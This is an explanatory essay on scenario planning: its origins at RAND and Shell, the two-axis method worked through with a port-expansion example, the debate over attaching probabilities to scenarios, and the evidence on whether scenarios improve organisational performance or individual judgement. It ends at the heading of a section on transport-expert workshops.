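# Scenario planning and its limits: whether imagining many futures improves preparedness or breeds worry

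## What is scenario planning, and what is it supposed to achieve?

Scenario planning is a method for making long-term decisions when the future is hard to predict. An organisation writes several contrasting accounts of how the future might unfold and checks how its options would fare in each, instead of planning for a single forecast. Military analysts in the United States began the practice in the 1950s, the oil company Royal Dutch Shell made it famous in the 1970s, and many companies and governments now use some version of it.

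Supporters of scenario planning expect people who have worked through several futures to be less attached to their assumptions and to react faster when events surprise them. But imagining many futures may mostly give people more to worry about. Psychologists use "worry" to mean repetitive, mostly verbal thinking about possible bad outcomes, which is hard to stop and often ends without a decision. A planning workshop partly resembles worry if it produces several alarming scenarios but no change of plan.

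### Scenarios, forecasts, contingency plans and exercises

Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, reviewed more than 400 full and partial definitions and found more agreement than decades of complaints about the lack of a shared definition would suggest. On the shared view, a scenario is a possible and plausible story about the future and the forces outside an organisation, and it belongs to a set of stories that are real alternatives to one another. Scenario planning means building several coherent, contrasting scenarios and examining how strategies fare in each. The scenarios are meant to test decisions, not to predict the future.

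The related terms are easiest to tell apart when applied to a single decision. Suppose a port handles a million containers a year and is nearly full. Its board must decide whether to spend £500 million on a second terminal, which would take five years to build and would double the port's capacity.

A forecast states what will happen or how likely it is, and people can later check it against events. A forecast for the port might give a 70% chance that demand will exceed 1.5 million containers a year by 2041. A scenario for the same year would be a page or two of narrative in which, say, two big shipping lines merge and move their business to a rival harbour up the coast, leaving the port with cheap berths and no ships. The board has to ask what the new terminal would be worth if this happened, even if no member believes it will.

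A contingency plan is a prepared response to one specified event. For example, if the port's largest customer gives notice, the finance director freezes the building contract within thirty days and the sales team offers the berth to three named competitors. In an exercise, people rehearse their response to an invented emergency by acting it out or talking it through. The talked-through kind is called a tabletop exercise. The port's managers, its bank and its builder might spend a morning pretending that it is 2030, the terminal is half finished and the largest customer has just left. They would find out whether anyone in the room has the authority to stop delivery of the cranes. Scenarios help the board to choose, whereas an exercise tests whether the people who would have to respond know what to do. *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) traces such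 role-playing to the war games of the 1950s and notes that it is now common in emergency preparedness and in the training of pilots and astronauts.

### From nuclear war to oil

The first scenarios came from the same setting as those war games. In the 1950s, Herman Kahn worked at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. According to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009), Kahn wrote out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union and used them to persuade the Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes, some much worse than others. The word "scenario" came from film and theatre. Spaniol and Rowland repeat one account in which the humorist Leo Rosten proposed it because "screenplay" did not sound dignified enough, and Kahn liked that it emphasized storytelling over forecasting.

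In the 1960s two corporate planners, Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of Shell, went to Kahn to see whether the idea would work in business. Both changed it. Kahn's scenarios were chains of events starting from the present, while Wilson and Wack described alternative end states and cared less about how the world would reach them.

Shell had a practical reason to be interested, because oil projects last longer than the six years covered by the planning system it introduced in 1965. According to Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers in Harvard Business Review (2013), Ted Newland began with a study of the year 2000, under a head of planning appointed in 1967. Wack (1985) recalls in *Scenarios* that one of the long-range studies concluded that the company could not go on expanding as before and that power in the oil market would pass from buyers to sellers. Shell tried scenarios experimentally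 in 1971, extended them to its central offices in 1972 and recommended them to the whole group in 1973, when it also phased out the old system. The oil crisis that autumn, which Wack's team had anticipated in outline, established the method's reputation.

Wack thought forecasts were dangerous because they were right most of the time, which led managers to rely on them even though they failed at turning points. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

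Consultants spread the method beyond Shell. *Scenario planning*, a short history by the Californian research institute SRI, lists the oil company ARCO and the chemical company DuPont among the users of SRI's approach. Peter Schwartz, who had worked at both SRI and Shell, co-founded the consultancy Global Business Network in 1988 and wrote the book from which most later practitioners learned. His firm's version combines two uncertainties, each with two possible outcomes, to make four futures. Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde, in *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*, attribute its success partly to its simplicity, which suited the 1980s because managers had less time and strategy departments had less money.

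The two-axis method is one of 23 ways of building scenarios that Bishop and colleagues counted, in eight families. Some use elaborate computer models. Others start from an imagined future and work backwards. John Anderson of NASA, for example, asked engineers to suppose that a one-day trip to Jupiter had already happened and to work out what technologies it must have needed. But Bishop and colleagues believe the two-axis method is so dominant that most practitioners do not know the others exist.

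### The two-axis method, step by step

The first step is to define the decision and the time horizon. A port operator, for example, might ask whether and when to build a second terminal, with 2041 as the horizon because a terminal opened in the early 2030s needs at least a decade of traffic to pay for itself. A topic like "the future of shipping" is too vague to test anything against. Planners often interview the decision-makers at this stage to find out what they already take for granted.

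Next the group lists the driving forces, meaning anything in the world that could affect the decision. Many groups use a checklist of political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal factors. The port's list might include tariffs, factory locations, the size of ships, rival harbours, interest rates, automated cranes and dredging rules.

Some of these forces are hardly uncertain. Wack called them predetermined elements, meaning events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to arrive. His example is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows it has fallen can predict that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares in about a week. For the port, the ships now under construction are predetermined elements, because in every scenario their owners will want berths of a certain depth in three years' time.

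The group then picks two of the remaining, uncertain forces that matter a great deal and could go either way. Derbyshire and colleagues describe a fuller, eight-stage procedure in which the planners first cluster related forces by cause and effect, then give each important cluster two extreme but plausible outcomes. In their example of a mining company that supplies metals for car batteries, sales of electric cars in five years might be 20 million or 100 million, and the Bank of England's interest rate might be −2% or 15%. They argue that the planners should rank the forces by how unsure they are which end of the range the result will be closer to. Doubt about the end points themselves is a poor guide, because a nervous group can always remove that doubt by widening the range.

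Suppose the port's two chosen uncertainties are whether regional trade grows quickly or slowly, and whether shipping lines call at many ports or concentrate on a few giant hubs. Combining them gives four futures.

| | Lines call at many ports | Lines concentrate on a few hubs |
|---|---|---|
| **Trade grows strongly** | *Full House*: demand doubles and ships queue outside the harbour | *Passed By*: trade booms, but the big ships go to the rival up the coast |
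| **Trade stagnates** | *Slow Tide*: the port keeps its customers and never quite fills up | *Empty Quay*: less trade, and most of it goes elsewhere |

The next step is to write the stories. Each must give the key events in order and explain who did what and why, so that a sceptical reader can see how the present led to that future. In *Passed By*, for instance, the rival harbour dredges a deeper channel in 2029, the two largest shipping lines sign long leases there in 2031, and smaller lines follow because their customers want the connections.

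Once the stories are written, the board tests its options against them. Building the whole terminal now looks excellent in *Full House* and ruinous in *Empty Quay*. Building nothing is sensible in both low-trade futures, but in *Full House* the port turns customers away for years. A third option is to buy the land, obtain the permits and build the quay wall now, leaving the cranes and the yard for later. This costs more in total than building everything at once and may not be the best choice in any of the four futures, but it would be acceptable in all of them. Planners call this a robust strategy. They can also compare options numerically, for example by calculating how much the board would regret each choice in each future. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, describe a similar case, an airport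 that expands in stages because its future demand and environmental limits are uncertain. Working through *Passed By* might also suggest an option that nobody had listed, such as turning the port into a feeder that serves the hub with small ships.

The last step is to choose signposts, which are observable events that show which scenario is unfolding and trigger a planned action. The port orders the cranes if it handles more than 1.1 million containers two years running, and sells the spare land if either of the two largest lines signs a long lease at the rival harbour.

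A group can get through the early part of this quickly. *Scenarios*, a facilitator's worksheet from the UK Government Office for Science, allots 45 to 60 minutes to developing the axes, assuming the group has already held a workshop on the driving forces. But Bishop and colleagues point out that it is hard to capture the uncertainties of the future in just two dimensions. Including more is unwieldy, since five uncertainties with three outcomes each give 3⁵, or 243, combinations, too many for a board to read as separate stories.

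Wack had a more damaging objection, based on experience. In its first French trial, Shell combined two obvious uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the government's oil policy, into four scenarios. These suggested only obvious and conflicting strategies, and managers could not use them to make decisions. Wack came to regard such grids as a first draft, useful for learning which outcomes were really uncertain and which only seemed so. The port's grid would deserve the same criticism if the board never asked what the rival harbour's owners want or can afford.

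Organisations can also skip testing their options altogether. Chermack and colleagues summarise research on 24 large Australian companies that published climate scenarios for investors. Most gave little detail on how they had built the scenarios or how the results had informed strategy, and only some showed a concrete change in how they invested or managed risk.

### The benefits claimed, and what would test them

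Supporters claim several different things for the method, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest.

Wack saw changing how managers think as the central aim of scenario planning. He argued that managers make decisions using a mental model of the world, and that their behaviour will not change unless the model does. A Shell executive who assumes that oil demand will grow smoothly will read any report as support for another refinery. To test whether scenarios weaken such assumptions, a researcher could ask managers to write down what drives their business before and after the exercise, and compare their answers with those of managers who spent the same time on ordinary planning. Participants' reports that the exercise was eye-opening would be weak evidence. A measured change in their beliefs would not by itself show that the exercise helped, since people can replace a sound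 belief with a worse one.

A related claim is that scenarios reduce overconfidence, the habit of being surer than one's record warrants. This is easier to measure, because it can be tested by calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If the port's managers give ranges for figures such as next year's traffic and fuel price, and are right to be 90% sure of each, about nine in ten of the true figures should fall inside. Scenario work should bring the actual proportion closer to 90%. Wider ranges alone prove little, because a range can be wide enough to include almost any outcome and be useless for planning.

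The third promise is that scenario planning makes strategies more robust or easier to change later. Researchers could test this by giving the same problem to groups with and without scenarios, then having outsiders judge the plans without knowing which groups used scenarios. A fair test would score the plans against futures that the planners never saw, because a staged terminal will naturally do well in the four futures for which the port designed it.

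Supporters also say that organisations with scenarios notice change sooner and respond faster. These are separate achievements, since an organisation can see trouble coming and still do nothing. Testing them requires dated records. For example, a researcher could check when a port first discussed a rival's dredging plans and when it acted, then compare those dates with those of similar ports that read the same news. The researcher would also need to count false alarms, because a board that treats every rumour as a warning will always be early.

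Researchers could do all of this with ordinary social science methods, but they have done little of it. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, observe that few of the 23 approaches have been tested for effectiveness. They blame the shortage of experiments partly on a belief among management scholars that a laboratory cannot reproduce the complexity of a real organisation. They agree that organisations are complex, but still think particular parts of the process are worth testing.

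### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

The longest-running disagreement in the field is over whether to assign probabilities to scenarios, for example whether the port's board should write "35%" next to *Full House*. General Electric's planners attached rough probabilities to their scenarios in 1971. Shell's planners refused to, and Wilson later came to agree with them. A colleague remembered Wack saying that any form of probability analysis "is an enemy to thinking".

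Some of the reasons for not assigning probabilities to scenarios are practical, and Millett, who disagrees with them, sets them out fairly. Once one scenario is rated most probable, managers treat it as the forecast and ignore the others, including the unlikely one that could ruin the company. Probabilities also imply more precision than anyone has. And teams that can agree on which scenarios are plausible rarely agree on how probable they are.

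The deeper objection to giving scenarios probabilities is that the probabilities must add up to 100%, which makes sense only if the list of outcomes is complete and no two can happen together, as on a roulette wheel. Shell's planners thought that no list of distant futures could be complete, because some of what may happen has not yet occurred to anyone. Derbyshire and colleagues, in the article on experiments, call this large-world uncertainty, as distinct from small-world uncertainty, where people can list every possibility and are unsure only which will come about. If the port gives its four stories probabilities of 35, 25, 25 and 15%, it leaves no room for a fifth. It could add "something else" to the list, but it would have little basis for choosing that probability, and no story against which to test the terminal.

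The economist John Maynard Keynes made a related point in 1937 about the price of copper or the rate of interest twenty years ahead: "We simply do not know." Derbyshire and colleagues add that a probability doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. They borrow the example of Miss Julie, who is betting on three tennis matches. In the first, she has studied both players and thinks they are evenly matched. In the second, she has never heard of either player. In the third, she knows that one is a professional and the other an amateur, but not which is which. She might say 50% each time, but she would be right to feel very differently about the three bets.

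Forecasters reply that a decision depends on odds whether or not anyone writes them down. Lawfare, the national-security publication, quotes Henry Kissinger, then US Secretary of State, wishing in 1973 for "estimates of the relevant betting odds". For example, suppose the port's full terminal would gain £300 million if demand turned out high and lose £200 million if it did not. If *p* is the probability of high demand, building pays on average only if 300*p* is greater than 200(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above 40%. A board that cares about the average result and votes to build is therefore assuming a chance of at least 40%, and leaving that figure unstated makes it harder to challenge. The advice to treat all scenarios as equally likely also assigns odds, because with four scenarios each gets 25%.

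Millett makes a similar complaint from practice. He says teams claim to treat all scenarios equally but then drift towards the ones that suit their company's culture and hopes, and that having to defend a probability exposes their hidden assumptions. He draws on more than 100 projects, but most used a method for computing probabilities that he helped to develop, so he has an interest in the conclusion. He answers the question in his title with "Yes, when...", provided there is enough time and money and managers are comfortable with probabilities.

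Part of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what the probability applies to. A story containing a dozen dated events will almost certainly not come true as written, so giving it a 35% probability is a mistake. But a forecaster can estimate the probability of "more than 1.5 million containers in 2041", because that claim will turn out either true or false, and there are no other possibilities. The scenario planners seem to me to be right that a forecaster can't list everything that might matter to the port. That is a reason to keep the stories, but it doesn't justify refusing to estimate anything.

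Several people on both sides have moved towards this position. Ramírez and Selin (2014) argue in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* that the either/or choice has held the field back. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), Scoblic and the psychologist Philip Tetlock propose combining scenarios with probabilistic forecasts. In an interview with Mechanical Dolphin, *The Only Winning Move* (2020), Scoblic criticises planners who talk as if nothing could be known about the future. He considers this as mistaken as the forecaster's opposite belief that a good enough model will reveal everything.

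In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman (2026) offer a procedure that they present as exploratory. Planners write scenarios in the usual way, break them down into drivers and early signals, and turn the signals into narrow questions that forecasters can answer with probabilities and later score. Planners then feed the answers back into the scenarios. The port would ask how likely it is that either of the two largest lines will sign a ten-year lease at the rival harbour before the end of 2029, rather than put a number on *Passed By* itself. The procedure suits near-term questions better than distant ones, because fewer unimagined things can happen in three years than in fifteen. The board would still have to judge how far a "yes" should move it towards *Passed By*.

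*Correction: in the paragraph beginning "Part of the quarrel dissolves", the last sentence should begin "On that the scenario planners seem to be right".*

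## Do organisations that plan with scenarios do better?

Nobody has shown convincingly that organisations that plan with scenarios do better. The case rests mostly on one company, Shell, and on a few studies that compare firms with and without some form of scenario planning. Shell's experience is better documented than most, but people who worked there disagree about it.

### Shell before the 1973 oil shock

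In early 1971 the oil companies agreed in Tehran how much tax producing countries would take on each barrel, and expected to renegotiate in 1975. Pierre Wack's team built Shell's first four global scenarios around that date. In the first, existing trends continued. In the second, the producing governments' take tripled. In the third, economic growth halved, and in the fourth, demand moved from oil to coal and nuclear power. Wack recalled that Shell's top managers found nothing in the scenarios to act on.

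The team then asked what each producing country would want. Iran's reserves would start to shrink from about 1976, so it would do better to raise prices than to pump faster. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so leaving oil in the ground was a better investment than selling it and banking the money. No producer had both ample reserves and a good use for the income from extracting them. Meanwhile, the consuming countries expected to import more every year.

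In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios in two families. In the first family, supply broke down around 1975, and the stories differed in whether companies, governments or nobody solved the problem. The second family described ways of avoiding a breakdown, and the team wrote it largely to show how unlikely they were. For one of these stories to come true, three very unlikely things had to happen. Explorers would have to find huge reserves in every promising region at once, though Shell's own staff gave each region a 30% chance. (If there were five regions with independent chances, the chance of success in all of them would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%.) The producers would have to use up their oil for money they could not spend. And with no spare capacity, the world would have to avoid any war, accident or surge in demand.

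By 1973 the team treated the disruption as certain and only its date as unknown. It told exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions. It told the refining and marketing side to expect slow growth, so a year or two of rising demand would no longer make up for overbuilding. Shell also warned the governments of the main oil-importing countries.

The embargo came in October 1973, about two years earlier than in the scenarios. It is hard to establish how much managers had done by then. Wack says the company gave its national businesses more freedom to decide for themselves, which helped it adjust. But he admits that in the months after the 1972 presentations "no more than a third" of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them, and that the embargo itself convinced the remaining doubters. The journalist Art Kleiner gives a more favourable account in *The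 man who saw the future*, published in strategy+business. He writes that Shell brought back many everyday cost savings it had dropped during the boom, and that it went from being what *Forbes* had called the "Ugly Sister" of the industry to one of the industry's two leaders. The other was Exxon, whose success Kleiner does not attribute to scenarios.

### How much did the scenarios contribute?

Shell had little time to use the warning, because the embargo came thirteen months after the September 1972 presentation. According to Wack, a new oil facility typically took five years to bring into service. Managers could cancel or delay projects in thirteen months, but they could not rebuild the company. Any advantage probably came from reacting faster once prices had risen.

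The warning was also milder than the legend suggests. Michael Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, reports in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) that the highest oil price in the January 1973 scenario book was $6.15 a barrel. Kleiner writes that the planners warned of a rise from $2 to as much as $10, and that the price reached $13 by 1975. The $10 figure may have come up later in 1973 or only in conversation. Either way, a manager who prepared for the highest price in the book would have prepared for less than half of the actual rise.

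Some decisions that the scenarios did influence turned out badly. The 1971 work suggested that expensive oil would favour coal and nuclear power, and in 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomic, which was developing a new type of reactor. It gave up its share in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices. Jefferson also says that Wack and his colleague Ted Newland were incorrigible optimists who overlooked the growing instability in the Middle East before the Iranian revolution. In his view, they also prepared too late for the collapse in oil prices that followed. In Kleiner's account, however, Newland recited "Humpty Dumpty" to Shell's managing directors in 1982 to warn them that the oil producers' cartel, OPEC, was about to break.

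Jefferson nevertheless calls the ability to think in alternative futures "a huge advantage". In his experience, the scenarios mainly reduced enthusiasm for big investments. In 1981, for example, senior managers wanted Shell's refinery planners in Europe to make a case for expansion, and he used a scenario called *Hard Times* to talk them out of it. Jefferson often remembers himself as the person who was right, so his recollections need some caution. The $6.15 figure is stronger evidence because it comes from the scenario book itself.

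Historians who have worked in the archives are divided too. Turnbull's *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (2022) reports that a fellow historian, Bretton Fosbrook, questions whether the scenarios affected Shell's operations at all and attributes much of Wack's reputation to later self-promotion. Turnbull welcomes this scepticism but says Wack's papers show that his work did influence the company. He adds that other oil companies were also warning governments about shortages. Jenny Andersson's *Ghost in a Shell* (2021) mentions a BP study that foresaw OPEC restricting supply. If Shell's rivals also expected trouble, foresight cannot explain why Shell did better.

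Andersson also argues that Shell used its scenarios to persuade governments and the public that the world still needed big oil companies. If so, the scenarios could have helped Shell without improving any of its investments. The archives leave little doubt that managers discussed the scenarios and sometimes acted on them. But nobody has credibly estimated their value, and Burt (2010), in *Revisiting and extending our understanding of Pierre Wack's the gentle art*, noted how little later research had investigated Wack's contribution.

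### Do firms that use scenarios earn more?

Shell's experience alone cannot settle the question, because nobody knows how the company would have done without Wack. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001), in *Does scenario planning affect performance?*, studied two British industries, water supply and IT consulting. In both, scenario use was associated with higher profits and returns on capital, according to the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009). The agency's reviewers found no other empirical study that had measured the effect of scenario planning on an organisation's performance.

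Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, followed about eighty firms from 2008 to 2015. They studied foresight in general, which includes scenarios but also, for example, watching for early signs of change. In 2008 they rated how much foresight each firm needed, given its environment, and how well developed its practices were. In 2015, firms whose practices had matched their needs were 33% more profitable than the average, and their market value had grown by 200% more.

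These differences are large, but stronger firms may be more likely to plan. A profitable company can afford a planning department, and a well-run one is likely to have good planners as well as good engineers and accountants. Suppose that half of 100 firms are well managed and earn a 12% return, while the other half earn 6%. Suppose also that 60% of the well-managed firms use scenarios but only 20% of the others do. Even if scenarios had no effect on returns, the 40 users would earn 10.5% on average, almost a third more than the 8% earned by the 60 non-users.

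Phelps and colleagues compared firms within one industry, which removes some differences between users and non-users but not this one. The seven-year gap in Rohrbeck and Kum's study helps more, because profits in 2015 cannot have caused planning in 2008, but good management in 2007 could have caused both. The European Environment Agency notes that the businesses using scenarios are mostly large firms in capital-intensive industries with planning horizons of more than ten years, so they differ from other firms even before they use scenarios.

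The timing of adoption can also mislead. *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention* (Balarezo and Nielsen, 2017) cites research showing that many more American firms began using scenarios after a series of external shocks. A firm that adopts a new method after an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, whatever the method. The bias can also make scenario planning look less useful than it is. The paper cites a survey of 166 firms that linked scenario use to less predictable markets, where firms might get poor results even if the method helps.

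Another problem with case studies is that successful companies are more likely to tell their stories. If 100 companies used scenarios and the method made no difference, ten might still do brilliantly for other reasons. Those ten would be in demand as speakers, and their planners might write books and found consultancies. Most of the failures would stay silent, and some would no longer exist. Someone who learned about scenario planning from business books would then read about ten successes and almost no failures.

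Kleiner describes one of the few published failures, a scenario project he ran for an internet service provider at the height of the dot-com boom. The group wrote three stories of easy success and a fourth, *Gruel*, in which investors stopped funding internet companies. Kleiner could not persuade his clients to take *Gruel* seriously. He thinks the company might still exist if it had built up some cash.

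### What reviewers have concluded

The European Environment Agency's reviewers collected 52 publications that tried to evaluate scenarios, leaving out the many that explain how to build them. They found "little compelling evidence" for the large benefits that people often claim. The few studies of effects were mostly favourable, particularly about what individuals learned, but some of this support was weak. In one study, for instance, participants rated their own communication skills more highly. The reviewers also noted that people often cite a few classic corporate stories as proof.

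Eight years later the evidence was not much better. Balarezo and Nielsen started with 409 articles and kept the 137 that contained theory, data or a detailed case. There were too few large studies for a meta-analysis, which pools the numerical results of many studies. They concluded that the evidence of benefits was insufficient and possibly unreliable, because much of it came from practitioners describing their own projects. Such accounts may be accurate, but practitioners are not neutral judges of their own work.

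Researchers know even less about how scenario planning might produce its effects. In *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, Frith and Tapinos (2020) try to fill this gap with a type of review that looks for how a measure leads to its result, and under what conditions. For example, security cameras in a car park may reduce theft by making thieves afraid of being caught, or by reminding drivers to lock their cars, and the two explanations suggest different places to put the cameras. Frith and Tapinos want the same kind of explanation for scenario workshops. They explicitly do not ask whether scenario planning works, so their review is not evidence that it improves results.

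Supporters still write with more confidence than these reviews justify. Chermack and colleagues mention the "proven advantages" of scenario planning, citing a 2023 review of reviews by Cordova-Pozo and Rouwette as part of their support. In the same article they call the method hard to define and measure, and ask for better ways to assess the quality of scenarios and their effects. The reviews show that hardly anyone has tested whether scenario planning works, even after half a century of use, so they do not show that it fails either.

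### Why do organisations ignore their own scenarios?

Scenarios can only improve results if someone acts on them, and often nobody does. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, go further than Wack and say that Shell "ignored" its first scenarios. They blame the small group of planners in London for not involving enough top leaders. Similarly, planners at a water utility in a large American city developed scenarios of supply and demand and handed them to operational managers, most of whom did not know what to do with them. When someone proposed another round ten years later, few people were interested.

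People who write scenarios are sometimes afraid to present them. At a large American transport company, senior managers had lively discussions about the future of electric trucks but were reluctant to take their stories to the top executives. One engineer explained that they were used to arguing from data, and that the scenarios might look like fiction. Other scenarios fail because they are too complicated. Wack later thought that the six he presented in 1972 were far too many, and in his second article of 1985 he describes another futurist's set of six as beautifully written but "impenetrable".

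A European Environment Agency review cites research suggesting that managers may also reject scenarios that identify threats for which they have no viable response. Scenario planning most resembles worry in these cases.

Even managers who believe in a scenario may be unable to fit it into the budget, because budgets usually rest on a single forecast. The port in the previous section, for example, could build its second terminal in stages. If the finance department evaluates that plan against a forecast of strong growth, building in stages just looks like a more expensive way to get the same berths. Its advantage appears only in futures that the budget leaves out. Schoemaker and Phadnis warn that companies often turn down flexible strategies for this reason. At Shell, they say, scenario planning became established only after the company had trained its staff and redesigned its whole business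 planning system.

They recommend combining scenarios with five other practices:

- strategies that leave room to change course, such as building in stages;
- continuous monitoring of the outside world, which includes watching signposts;
- an organisation that can change its operations quickly;
- clear arrangements for who receives information and who decides;
- leaders who can tolerate uncertainty.

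Their main success story is a chemical producer they call Alchemy, which wrote four scenarios for its supply chain in Asia and the Pacific around 2011. Leaders from 18 business units took part. The company gave priority to projects that made sense in several scenarios. By mid-2014 these had progressed smoothly, and the company was suspending projects that suited only one scenario. This is good evidence that the scenarios influenced what the company did, but weaker evidence that it did better as a result, because nobody knows what a similar firm without scenarios would have achieved.

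The advice is sensible, but it makes the method harder to evaluate, because a company with flexible plans, good information, quick decisions and capable leaders would probably do well without scenarios. Schoemaker also founded a scenario-planning consultancy. The failures in the article are cases that he and Phadnis know first-hand, so an outsider cannot tell how typical they are.

### Is the real benefit learning?

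Many supporters reply that profits are the wrong measure. Wilkinson and Kupers, in Harvard Business Review, say that Shell's scenarios were never really about predicting the future. On this view, scenarios can change how managers think, which is the benefit Wack sought, even if nobody can trace a particular decision to them.

Profit figures might miss such a benefit because preparation, like insurance, can be worth its cost and still look wasteful until something goes wrong. Suppose that building in stages costs the port an extra £40 million but would save it £300 million if its largest customer left. A researcher who compares ports during five calm years will see only the extra cost.

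The best example of slow learning comes from NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston. In 2005 the centre's new director asked for a twenty-year strategy, according to Chermack and colleagues' summary of a study co-written by a NASA insider. A team chosen from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios, including one in which the centre brought together the work of commercial and international partners. The leaders rejected these scenarios in 2006, partly because many thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and wrote their own around the centre's traditional role. But discussion of the partnership idea continued, and the centre later formed alliances with industry and created the post of chief technologist.

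The scenarios may well have made NASA more open to partnerships. But private companies were also learning to fly to orbit in those years, which would have pushed NASA towards partnerships anyway. The example also shows how the learning defence can become impossible to refute, because supporters can claim a success if leaders adopt a scenario and can still say that it influenced their later thinking if they reject it.

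Learning must also influence a decision to benefit the organisation. Balarezo and Nielsen describe the expected benefits as a sequence in which people first think differently, then decide better, and finally the organisation performs better. Controlled studies of individual judgement can test the first two steps but not the last. Frith and Tapinos consider only managers who attend the workshops. They leave open whether anyone learns from reading a report about the workshops, and in a large company most people will see only the report. Chermack and colleagues add that Australian firms that hire consultants to write their climate scenarios may lose much of the opportunity to learn.

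A company with many subsidiaries could test the defence properly. It could draw lots to decide which subsidiaries work through scenarios this year and which wait, with the second group spending the same time on ordinary planning. The draw would prevent the better-run subsidiaries from choosing the method for themselves. Before starting, the researchers would write down what they would count as learning, which might include how many options each subsidiary considers for a major investment, how much of its spending it could still cancel, and how long it takes to change its budget after bad news. These would appear in company records long before any effect on profits.

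The experiment would need to run for several years, preferably long enough to include at least one serious surprise. Subsidiaries that talk to one another would blur the comparison, so the company might have to assign whole regions at random. If the two groups still considered the same options and changed their budgets at the same speed, supporters could no longer argue that scenario planning has a real benefit that profit figures miss.

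## Do people decide differently after working with scenarios?

People often choose differently after working with scenarios. In the few experiments so far, participants moved towards more flexible investments, picked strategies that held up in more futures, and became more willing to drop a failing strategy. There is much less evidence that the new choices were better. The experiments also gave conflicting results on whether scenarios make people more or less sure of their judgements.

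There is little research on this question. For *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues searched for earlier experiments on whether scenarios influence managers' judgement and found three, all with students.

### Do scenarios make people less sure?

Supporters expect scenarios to reduce overconfidence, and Schoemaker found some evidence for this in 1993. He asked MBA students to estimate figures such as a firm's future profit margin or market share, and to give a range they were 90% sure would contain the true value. The students gave wider ranges after a scenario exercise, which suggests they had become less sure.

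Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, found that students who read scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than students who read none. The 186 participants, all psychology undergraduates, read no scenario, one scenario or two conflicting scenarios about how a quantity might change, such as the murder rate in Chicago or the population of the world. They then forecast that quantity for the next fifty years. Students who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

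Phadnis and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. First, Schoemaker, unlike Kuhn and Sniezek, had no control group, so he could not separate the effect of the scenarios from the effect of asking people for a range twice. People may widen a range because being asked again can imply that their first answer was too narrow. Second, Schoemaker's students knew more about their subject, since they chose the business issues themselves. A student who has never thought about Chicago's murder rate may feel better informed after reading almost anything about it, whereas someone who knows an industry already has assumptions that a scenario can challenge.

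The two experiments also measured different things, so their results may conflict less than they seem to. Kuhn and Sniezek asked for confidence ratings as well as ranges, and treated the ranges as a sign of uncertainty. The ratings rose whichever scenarios the students read, but the number and type of scenarios affected their uncertainty. A person can be less certain about the future and more confident in their forecast. For example, a port manager who widens a traffic forecast from 1.2–1.6 million containers to 1.0–1.8 million has good reason to feel surer that the true figure will fall inside the range.

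*Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* later found another way a second scenario can raise confidence. People who saw two opposing scenarios made more extreme forecasts from a given scenario than people who saw it alone, and they were more confident in those forecasts. For example, planners might forecast 1.9 million containers for *Full House* on its own, but 2.1 million if they also see *Empty Quay*. This is awkward for a method that relies on contrasting stories. But the participants were judging what would happen within a scenario, so they may have been no surer about which scenario was coming.

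Schoemaker suggested that the wider ranges came from the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed story more probable than a general claim that the story includes. For example, "the port loses its largest customer because a rival dredges a deeper channel" cannot be more likely than "the port loses its largest customer", but it often feels more likely. In his view, vivid scenarios make extreme futures seem more probable than they are, and this bias widens people's ranges and offsets their overconfidence.

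Derbyshire and colleagues doubt this explanation because their own similar experiment did not reproduce Schoemaker's findings. They also count the work of Phadnis and colleagues as a failed replication. Schoemaker objected that the later studies used different procedures. In their reply, Derbyshire and colleagues accept that his 1993 article never tested the conjunction fallacy directly, but say that a real effect should usually survive a change of procedure. That is reasonable, but it fits poorly with their claim that there is no such thing as a conceptual failure to replicate, meaning a failure in a study that tests the same idea by different methods. If a change of setting can always excuse a negative result, that result is weak evidence against the theory.

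The wording of the instructions may matter as much as the stories. Planners who use the two-axis method usually ask for extreme but "plausible" outcomes, hoping to free people from thinking about what is likely. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested the effect of wording online with 264 graduates. Each participant studied diagrams of the forces affecting British house prices and Covid deaths in England, saw the current figures, and gave a high and a low value for a date some months ahead. The researchers asked some people for "probable" values, some for "plausible" values and some for "surprising" values.

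For house prices, with a starting figure of £264,244, the average gap between the high and low values was £174,000 or more in the "surprising" group. It was £83,000–£100,000 for "plausible" and £66,000–£85,000 for "probable", depending on how complicated the diagram was. The Covid result is weaker. "Surprising" produced wider ranges than "plausible" only among people who saw the simpler diagram, and their answers varied a great deal.

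The experiment suggests that many people take "plausible" to mean something close to "probable", so a group that follows the usual instructions may write rather tame scenarios. Asking for surprises is an easy remedy. But we would expect people who were asked for surprising numbers to supply them, and the experiment did not test whether wider ranges would change anyone's decision.

### Three workshops with transport experts

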